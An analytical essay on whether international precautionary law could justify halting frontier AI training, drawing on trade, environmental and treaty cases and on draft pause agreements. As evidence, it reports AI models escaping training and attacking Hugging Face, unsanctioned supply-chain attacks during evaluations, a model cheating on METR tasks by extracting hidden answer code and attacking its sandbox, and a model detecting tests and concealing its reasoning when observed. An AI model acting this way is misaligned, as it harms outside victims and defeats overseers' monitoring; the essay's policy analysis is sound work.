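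Another argument for acting at the training stage does not depend on accidents. Once a dangerous model exists, a thief can copy it or the developer can publish it, and no government can then recall every copy. Training is the last stage at which a government can act before there is a dangerous model to steal. The argument resembles the case against releasing gene drives and has the same weakness, since good security and a ban on publication might prevent copies from spreading with less disruption.

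### The 2001 articles on hazardous activities

The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) fit the training of AI models better than Principle 15 does. The UN's International Law Commission wrote them for lawful activities that could cause significant harm in other countries. They define harm as harm to people, property or the environment, so an AI catastrophe would not have to damage nature to count as harm.

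Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The document describes an "ultrahazardous" activity as one whose danger rarely materialises but could be grave if it did. Many people who worry about AI describe its risk this way. The courts in the climate cases left it unclear how an unlikely catastrophe should count, but the Commission's rules plainly cover it.

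Responsibility falls first on the state where the activity takes place. The International Law Commission treated territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction and gave it priority when two states both have a claim to regulate. If an American company trained a model in a data centre in Norway, Norway would have to take the preventive steps, even though the developer was foreign. If a company split a training run between data centres in several countries, each government would presumably be responsible for the part on its territory.

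Article 1 sets the difficult condition by limiting the rules to harm that an activity causes "through [its] physical consequences". The Commission required a physical link between the activity and the damage in order to exclude harm from economic and monetary policy. It gave the example of a weapons store. The later use of the weapons in a war is not a consequence of storing them, because storage does not entail that anyone will fire them. But an accidental explosion is an inherent risk of storing them, because they are explosive.

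If someone trains a model and a criminal later uses it to design a poison, the crime is like the firing of the weapons, and the articles probably do not cover the training. A model that escapes from a training run and disables a foreign hospital's power supply is more like the exploding store. A lawyer could still object that software lacks the physical quality the Commission had in mind, but the better answer is that training takes place on physical machines connected by physical networks, and that patients without power suffer physical harm. An escaped model that only copied confidential files would be much harder to bring under the articles.

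The International Law Commission refused to attach a list of dangerous activities to its 2001 articles, because new technology would soon make it outdated and because risk usually depends on how and where people carry out an activity. The lack of a list helps the case for including AI, which nobody would have listed in 2001. But the second reason also means that governments could not classify all training as hazardous under the articles. Pre-training on isolated computers and reinforcement learning with internet access, for example, would need separate assessments.

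Where the articles apply, an activity needs the state's prior authorisation. Before deciding, the state must assess the risk, notify the countries that might be harmed and wait up to six months for their response. If it fails to notify a country that has reason to expect harm, that country can ask for consultations. While these continue, the state must, on request, reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Few general texts on hazardous activities provide for even a short halt like this. The International Law Commission made clear that affected countries get no veto, and that a state's failure to prevent harm does not make the activity itself illegal.

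The articles are not a treaty, and in 2015 the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no agreement based on them. But some of their content is customary law, such as the duty to use due diligence against cross-border environmental harm. The provisions on disastrous harm to people and on suspension have less support outside the text, so a state that relied on them against another would mainly be making a diplomatic argument.

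An older rule might cover attacks on foreign computers. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the ICJ held in the *Corfu Channel* case that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. The rule is not limited to environmental harm, but the word "knowingly" makes it poorly suited to precaution. A government that had no reason to expect an escape would not breach it, though that is harder to claim after the incidents of 2026.

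### Electricity and emissions

Environmental law certainly covers one effect of training, the greenhouse gas emissions from generating the electricity it uses. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and training accounts for part of that. If the electricity comes from gas or coal, the duties in the climate opinions apply to the government that licenses the power station or the data centre, as they would if it licensed a steelworks.

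Carbon dioxide emissions are the firmest legal connection between precaution and AI training, but the least useful for justifying a halt. The duty depends on how much carbon dioxide is emitted, regardless of what the model can do, so a company could comply by buying cleaner power and then go ahead with the same training run. A government that cited emissions to stop a run it feared for other reasons would also invite the charge of pretext.

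### Trade rules

The SPS Agreement contains the most detailed international rules on acting with incomplete evidence, but it does not apply to AI. It covers measures against pests, diseases and disease-carrying organisms, and against additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, drink and animal feed. The biotech panel read "pest" broadly enough to include unwanted plants, but an AI model still fits none of these categories. A government therefore cannot justify a temporary ban on AI under Article 5.7, but it also does not have to meet the agreement's requirement to base a measure on a risk assessment.

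A government that only stopped training on its own territory might face no trade complaint. It could face one if it also barred foreign companies from selling AI services based on models they had trained elsewhere, or restricted exports of the chips needed for training. The General Agreement on Trade in Services requires market access only in the sectors each country has agreed to open. In a 2005 dispute over online gambling, the Appellate Body held that a complete ban on supplying a service across borders amounted to a quota of zero. A ban on supplying AI services across borders could therefore breach a market-access commitment even if it treated domestic and foreign companies equally.

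Exceptions in the WTO's goods and services agreements let governments take measures "necessary" to protect human life or health. Druzin and colleagues cite the asbestos case, in which the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a French ban in 2001. The Appellate Body let governments rely on qualified minority opinion, as it had in the hormones dispute. But asbestos was a known carcinogen, so France had far more certainty about the harm than any government has about extinction from AI.

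A ban must also avoid arbitrary discrimination. The United States lost part of the gambling case because its law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A country that halted foreign developers' training but let a favoured domestic company continue would have the same problem.

Governments could also invoke the exceptions for essential security, which cover action in wartime or in an "emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States maintains that each country decides for itself. Security may be the easier argument for restricting chips, but it would do little to justify a halt as a precaution for humanity as a whole.

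### Moratoria in the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, contains the only clause in these treaties that mentions an AI moratorium. Article 16(4) requires each party to consider whether "a moratorium or ban" or some other response is needed for uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party need not impose a ban. Druzin and colleagues quote the clause in support of keeping untested products off the market, but it concerns uses and does not mention training.

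Other parts of the convention come closer to covering training. Its duties apply throughout an AI system's life, and the Council of Europe explains that governments must make those responsible act early against risks. However, Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The attack on Hugging Face suggests how a test might lose this exemption, but an uneventful pre-training run would normally keep it. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence.

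The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, governments may either apply the convention's obligations or take different measures that achieve its aims. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treatment of public and private actors to the organisation where states negotiated the treaty. Most frontier developers are private companies, so each party has considerable freedom in how it regulates them.

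Five signatories must ratify the convention before it takes effect, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It was not yet in force on 3 June 2025, when the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude it, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025). The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States had all signed it on the day it opened for signature, but a signature alone does not oblige a state to carry out Article 16(4).

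### The appeals of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, within days of the AI industry's own warnings, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to governments and AI developers that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change". According to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, he said the race for more powerful AI was increasing existential risks. He asked states and companies to "chart a path for action" on frontier models through international bodies, on the basis of human rights law. In the passages made public, he spoke of irreversibility, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration does, but mentioned neither precaution nor a halt.

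Two days later, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from company leaders require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer.

Türk's letter is not legally binding. It could still matter in a later case, because European judges have tended to hold governments responsible when officials knew of a danger and did nothing. A lawyer for the victims of an AI accident would certainly cite it. The government's lawyers would reply that the letter named no company, model or training run, whereas the experts in Istanbul had identified the rubbish tip and the gas.

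## The cases compared, and the evidence on frontier AI held against their tests

In all eight cases, someone could act before anyone had proved harm. The cases differ in who could act, how much evidence they needed and what had to happen afterwards.

| Case | Who may act | Evidence that triggers action | Who bears the burden | How long the measure lasts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef hormones (lasting bans under the SPS Agreement) | Importing government | A risk assessment of the specific hazard, which may rest on a qualified minority view | The exporting country makes an initial case, then the government must answer it | No limit | By a WTO panel, if an exporting country complains |
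| Temporary bans (Article 5.7) | Importing government | Evidence too thin or unreliable for an adequate risk assessment | The government in the apples dispute, the exporting countries in the biotech dispute | Until the evidence allows an assessment | By the government, within a reasonable time, while it seeks the missing information |
| Modified organisms (Cartagena Protocol) | Importing country | Too little information about effects on biodiversity, after a risk assessment | Mostly the exporter, who may have to carry out and pay for the assessment | No limit | When the exporter brings new evidence, or when the importing country chooses |
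| Fish stocks | States that share the stock | An estimate at or near a limit set beforehand, with a wider margin if data are poor | Nobody has to prove harm once states have agreed the rule | Until the stock recovers (16 years, renewable, for the Arctic ban) | Regular scientific checks |
| Antibiotics and sandeel | Legislature or government | Science that supports a real risk, weighed against the costs of acting | The challenger, who must show a serious error | No fixed limit | By the authority as new data appear, and by judges after a challenge |
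| Deep-sea mining | Sponsoring state, which must act | Plausible indications of potential risk | Unsettled, but contractors must assess impacts first | As long as the risk lasts | As new knowledge shows old safeguards to be inadequate |
| Interim orders | International court, at a state's request | A plausible right and a real risk of irreparable harm before judgment | The state that wants the order | Until judgment, or until arbitrators revoke the order | By the court or the arbitrators |
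| Climate opinions | Every state, which must act | A risk of significant harm, even an uncertain one | Usually the state that alleges a breach | As long as the risk lasts | Continuous, with a stricter duty as risk and knowledge grow |

Conjecture was hardly ever enough to justify a precautionary measure. The main exception is the Arctic fishing ban, which the parties adopted without any evidence that fishing would do harm there. They could do so because all of them agreed and no fleet lost anything. In the other cases, thin evidence sometimes supported precaution and sometimes counted against it. When evidence is thin, an importing country has more freedom under Article 5.7 and the Cartagena Protocol, and fishing states must leave a larger margin. But Ireland's request over the MOX plant and Europe's first defence of the hormones ban both failed because the evidence was thin. Consent explains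 much of this difference. A government can act on very little evidence where states have agreed beforehand how to treat uncertainty, but judges look for evidence about the particular hazard when a government wants to impose a measure on a country that objects.

The cases also differ on whether action is optional. Importing governments and the European legislature were free to do nothing, but fishing states and states that sponsor seabed mining have a duty to respond, as do all states since the climate opinions. These duties leave the choice of response largely open, and none automatically requires a halt.

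### A request to halt one training run

No international body can stop a training run today. Suppose one could, under a treaty that required it to take precautions but did not define the evidence it needed. In August 2026, a member state asks that body to halt training of the successor to Astra, a model OpenAI was then preparing for release.

OpenAI ranks dangerous capabilities under its internal Preparedness Framework. A model counts as "Critical" for cyber-attacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level.

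If the treaty put the burden of proof on developers, as the *World Charter for Nature* did, that admission would be enough to decide the request. A company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability has not shown that its model is safe, and the successor would presumably be at least as capable. Under any other version of precaution, the treaty body would have to examine the evidence behind the admission.

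### Whether the risk is more than theoretical

On its own, "cannot rule out" describes the theoretical uncertainty that the WTO's judges refused to count as a risk in the hormones case. Druzin and colleagues face the same problem when they rely on general agreement that the risk of human extinction from AI is "non-zero", because the same is true of almost every activity.

But OpenAI's admission followed tests, and further tests soon strengthened it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI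 model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an expert-led assessment, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

Irregular, an outside security company, found a similar jump when it had models attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for Astra, and on medium ones from 15 to 30 per cent.

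The request passes this test for cyber-attacks. However, a capability does harm only if it is used against a victim. OpenAI names two ways this could happen, misuse by criminals and unauthorised action by the model itself. During training, nobody outside the company can use the model unless someone steals a copy, so the main danger is that the model might act without authorisation. The attack on Hugging Face shows that this danger is also real, although Astra was not involved.

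### Evidence about a model that nobody has trained

Europe lost the first hormones case because its most alarming studies concerned whole categories of hormones rather than residues in meat. A regulator who wants to stop a training run has a worse problem, because the model does not exist yet and nobody can study it. Druzin and colleagues quote a description of a Californian bill that was meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The state's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. A WTO panel would probably have asked what research supported a measure against such a model.

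Testers already draw conclusions about models that do not yet exist. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create danger through automated AI research or through models copying themselves out of human control. It relied on that judgement when it evaluated a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and checked that the new model's architecture, means of acting and training incentives had not changed in ways that mattered to the risk. If evaluators can extend a reassuring judgement to later models on those conditions, a regulator can do the same with an alarming one.

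The inference is fairly strong for capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. A regulator could therefore be confident that Astra's successor would be better at hacking, but not about how much better.

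The inference is weak for conduct. OpenAI gave both models hacking tasks that were very hard or impossible, and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. But AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Because Astra appeared to behave better than its predecessor in one setting and worse in another, these results are not a responsible basis for predicting how the next model would behave.

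The evidence is therefore specific enough about what the successor could do, but the result is unclear on whether the successor would act outside its limits during training.

### Three readings of one model

Article 5.7 covers insufficient evidence but not mere remaining doubt. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be to tell which describes frontier AI.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol complicated the measurement by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

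| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The first figure is a day and a half of skilled work, and the last is nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

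Supporters of a halt could argue that the evidence is insufficient in the strict sense, because METR's result changes about 24-fold with one decision about scoring. The WTO Appellate Body accepted in the apples case that extensive research may still fail to produce reliable results. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It found that standard limits on the computing power a model may use during a test affect the model's measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

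The developer could answer that METR reached a conclusion anyway. METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It did not believe that the model would fully automate AI research, or that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A panel that followed the apples ruling might say that if the evidence was enough for METR's judgement, it is also enough for a risk assessment.

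Much depends on which question the assessment has to answer. The evidence on cyber-attacks became much firmer within weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) still called it "preliminary" on 18 August, and OpenAI reached a firm conclusion on 1 September. A halt justified by ignorance of Astra's hacking ability would have lost its basis after 25 days. The treaty body could then have defended a longer measure only with a proper assessment of how likely the capability was to cause harm, the kind of assessment Europe should have made of hormones.

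There is much less evidence on whether AI will soon speed up its own development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that researchers have no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research and do not clearly understand what data they would need. The request therefore passes the test of insufficient evidence on this question.

A government that relies on Article 5.7 must also look for the missing information, and most of it is inside the companies. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's account before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. METR warned the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. A treaty body with no right of access to the companies' information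 could not meet the duty to investigate, even if the evidence it had was truly insufficient.

### The opinion of qualified experts

Under the hormones rulings, a government may also rely on rigorous minority science from qualified experts. The strongest candidate is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), in which more than 20 researchers examine whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The group is clearly qualified, and it is not clear that they are a minority.

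Chan and colleagues' argument begins with a feedback loop in which AI systems do more of the research, which produces better AI systems, which do still more of it. But each further advance tends to be harder to find than the last. They express the balance between these two effects as a number, r. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite estimates from past AI research that put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

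Chan and colleagues acknowledge possible obstacles to the acceleration. Limited data suggest that it could not happen if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, and nobody knows whether they do. Another possible obstacle is that training runs can take three months or more. Anthropic reports that the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026, but Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off the loop, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

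According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), AI's demonstrated usefulness as a research assistant is not evidence that AI is improving itself in a sustained way with little human direction, and whether it could do so is uncertain because it is still weak at long, complex tasks. Chan and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts led by Bengio, for the points that nobody has yet solved the problem of using AI reliably to oversee other AI and that a loss of control could end in human extinction.

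A reviewing tribunal would ask whether the research supports the measure, not which side was right, and the request for a halt fails this test most clearly. Chan and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting, isolated computers for some work, and preparing ways to pause particular kinds of automated research. They do not recommend halting the next training run, and they tell policymakers to weigh the benefits lost by delaying progress. A government that cited their paper to justify an immediate halt would be going beyond what its own experts recommend.

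Individual warnings are more urgent. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He is plainly qualified, and his change of mind deserves attention because he used to be more optimistic. As legal evidence, though, his statement resembles Dr Lucier's estimate about hormones in beef, which the judges set aside because he had not studied the residues himself. A tribunal could not test Christiano's view until he published the analysis behind it.

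### Plausible indications

The request to halt AI training easily passes the test that triggers a sponsoring state's duty to take precautions. The most telling evidence may be AISI's disclosure that, during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. AISI, which specialises in testing dangerous models, failed to prevent the incident.

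OpenAI can point to the test in which Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, and it calls Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best keeps to what people intend. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to explain that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

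METR raised a related difficulty in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of safety unless testers have another way to check how the model was reasoning. A developer could fairly object that, on this view, no test result would count in its favour. METR answers that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems, which a test before release does not give them.

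Evidence that passes this test does not oblige a state to halt training. It is doubtful that the duty applies outside environmental harm. Where it does apply, it requires a state to investigate, regulate and supervise, so a government that let OpenAI train the successor without asking how the company would contain it would probably breach it.

### Whether a halt would be proportionate

The sandeel tribunal asked whether a ban could contribute to its aim, whether it was a genuine means to that aim, and whether the government had weighed the costs.

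A halt that binds only OpenAI would prevent an escape during OpenAI's own training run. It would do much less to keep dangerous hacking tools from criminals, because other developers would continue training. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models may not repeat the latest jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found this Chinese model significantly behind the newest leaders. A halt at OpenAI alone might therefore delay the spread of such tools through open models by some months, and through its closest commercial rivals by less. A halt covering every frontier developer would do far more to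 keep them from criminals.

The second condition rules out pretexts. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. A treaty body could reduce this danger by applying the same test to every developer, as the British and Scottish bans applied to every fishing vessel.

OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence available on the burden of a halt, and each side could use it. According to *Path to Astra*, the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher standards for their safety and security, and restarted the main run on 28 August. This undermines any claim that a short halt is unbearable. It also suggests that isolation, restricted internet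 access and constant monitoring may be enough to let training resume, in which case a longer halt would be excessive. But OpenAI set the standards and decided that it had met them, so the treaty body would want someone else to check.

The treaty body would also have to weigh the losses a halt would cause other people. OpenAI argues that models like Astra should help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers do, and it says it is reporting the two new V8 flaws to the software's maintainers. A longer halt would delay any medical or scientific advances that the successor might bring. Nobody has put figures on these losses. The English sandeel ban failed because the government had not weighed a loss it knew about, and a treaty body that ignored the losses from a halt would repeat that error.

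On this evidence, an indefinite halt would fail the test. It is unclear whether a short halt would pass if it ended once independent inspectors confirmed that the training computers were properly isolated. That would depend on whether the treaty body could show that inspection during training would not give the same protection.

### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein's more basic objection is that precaution cannot guide this choice at all. He argues that the principle, in its strong form, forbids any course that might cause serious harm, and that every course might do so. Training Astra's successor could produce a model that escapes. Halting the training could leave flaws in hospital computers for criminals to find, or hand the lead to a less careful developer. Applied evenly, the principle would forbid both. In his view, people overlook this because they consider only one set of risks.

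He offers psychological reasons for the one-sidedness. People tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, so the damage a new technology might do is more vivid to them than the benefits they would forgo. Many also assume that natural things are safer than artificial ones, although some natural things, such as tobacco, are harmful. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching project at the University of Texas, applies his criticism to AI and repeats his verdicts that the principle is "hopelessly vague" and "incoherent". It doubts that AI's dangers are known well enough to trigger precaution. Even if they were, the project argues, somebody would still have to compare risks and benefits, and the principle would not help with that.

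Critics on the side of industry add that precaution does practical damage. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, argues in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that it can distort regulators' priorities, disguise protectionism and stifle further innovation. AEI prefers rules for specific applications of AI to one general regime. The trade cases give some support to the worry about protectionism, since exporters regularly suspected that a health rule was helping domestic farmers. But rules for applications would not have covered the events of summer 2026, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were not part of any product.

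### Three replies

Few of the legal texts contain the principle Sunstein attacks. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rules out lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delaying protective measures, but it does not forbid any activity. A rule that merely permits governments to act cannot paralyse them, since they remain free to choose the less dangerous course. His criticism is much more damaging to versions that put the burden of proof on an activity's proponent, such as the 1998 Wingspread statement, which Ethics Unwrapped quotes. It also has some force against the duty version when both action and inaction threaten serious harm. A treaty body would then still have to compare the two harms, as the proportionality test requires.

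Sunstein himself offers another reply, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which limits precaution to potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can state. This removes most of the paralysis, because the ordinary costs of a halt, such as lost profits and delayed products, would no longer count as reasons for equal caution. But if a halt let a hostile government develop the most dangerous models first, either halting or continuing could lead to catastrophe, and the narrower principle would be as unhelpful as the broad one. His requirement to use the least costly effective means would also still apply, and it favours isolation and inspection over a halt if they work.

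The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave the most exact reply in 2006. He borrowed from John Rawls, who had described when it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Gardiner argued that precaution makes sense as maximin when

- decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees;
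- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes they consider are realistic.

Under the last condition, people cannot justify a measure just by imagining a disaster. Together the conditions meet Sunstein's objection because they will not normally hold for both an activity and its prohibition.

A request to halt Astra's successor meets them only in part. Nobody has reliable probabilities for a loss of control, so the first condition holds for that danger. It holds less well for cyber-attacks, where test results give at least a rough idea of the probabilities. Given the incidents, a loss of control is realistic enough to consider, though extinction would require many further steps that nobody has observed. The second condition is the most contested, because people who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about the gains above the minimum. A fixed-term halt only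 postpones those gains, so a three-month halt meets the condition more easily than an indefinite one.

The request is weakest on the third condition, which requires that milder options, such as training on isolated computers under inspection, could also end in an unacceptable outcome. OpenAI's failures to contain its agents are some evidence that these options could, but the company changed its controls after the Hugging Face incident, and the evidence on how well the new controls work comes mostly from OpenAI.

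Maximin also assumes that the cautious option avoids the worst outcome. A halt at one company does not avoid it if a rival's model could escape or fall into criminal hands in the same way. Gardiner's conditions therefore give more support to a halt covering every frontier developer than to the one the member state requested.

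## What a precautionary halt clause in an AI agreement would contain

Only an agreement between states could halt every frontier developer at once, and researchers have drafted several since 2023. The drafts differ most on what evidence a halt requires. Some would ban large training runs from the start and require evidence before allowing them again. Others would let training continue under inspection and stop it if inspectors found something dangerous.

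### Drafts that halt training by default

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states ban any AI system that took more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, to develop. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits.

Miotti's proposed treaty would ban training above a compute limit without requiring evidence about the particular model. A new international agency could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. States would review the limit at least once a year, mainly to lower it as algorithms became more efficient.

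In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, published a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new models, and a limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing ones. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

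MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They presume that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict, since developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025. Below it, an international technical body could still pause a run that showed "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour, though the draft does not define "worrisome".

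MIRI's proposed ban has no end date. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a review conference every three years, but fundamental changes would need the consensus of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the ban in place indefinitely, though either could also leave on 12 months' notice.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explained it in an article that Mint carried. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make chips that can only run approved models. Countries would gradually retire their existing training chips. The proposal would allow some research on training chips in "scientific preserves" under international control.

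In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday suggested a pause of perhaps ten years. Starting it would be a political decision that required no test result. The length of the pause would depend partly on how quickly training became more efficient, because more efficient methods would make it easier to train a powerful model on a small, hidden stock of chips.

Tens of thousands of people have signed a public statement from late 2025 that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. This ban has a clearer ending condition than the hardwired pause, but the statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

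### Drafts that halt training on a finding

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a "conditional" treaty after reviewing other drafts. A training run that crossed a compute threshold would be inspected rather than automatically stopped. National AI safety institutes such as Britain's AISI would test the model at intervals during development, and private auditors would check the company's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the company pause.

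The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose is unclear about whether training must stop after an inconclusive audit. They write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that doubt would be enough to stop training. But they require a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that training could continue until the institutes reach that finding.

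Inconclusive audits may be common. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. If a treaty did not specify the consequences of an inconclusive audit, governments would have to argue about them after the inspection, when a company's investment was at stake.

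Scholefield and colleagues trace this problem to a disagreement about who must prove what. Luca Righetti assumes that regulators will have to show danger, so he wants tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence" of safety, as other dangerous industries do. They concede that the best evidence would be an explanation of how a model reaches its conclusions, which developers cannot yet give.

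Two other proposals fall between a ban and an inspection regime. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with a mandatory pause until the government has measures that allow training to resume. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models for customers. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would wait until automated AI research crossed a preset danger threshold, then give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work.

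| Proposal | What stops training | Evidence needed about a model | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | None | Compelling evidence that advanced AI can be built safely |
| MIRI | A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or a pause order on a smaller run | None above the limit, "worrisome" signs below it | American and Chinese consensus, or the technical body's approval for a paused run |
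| Hardwired pause | An end to the production of training chips | None | No fixed condition, perhaps ten years |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A finding by AI safety institutes | Unacceptable risk | No condition given |
| AI Futures Project | A government order | None | Measures that allow training to resume |

Draft agreements that halt training by default postpone arguments about evidence until governments consider lifting the halt. No AI agreement has reached that stage, but governments have faced it with the moratorium on commercial whaling.

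### The whaling moratorium

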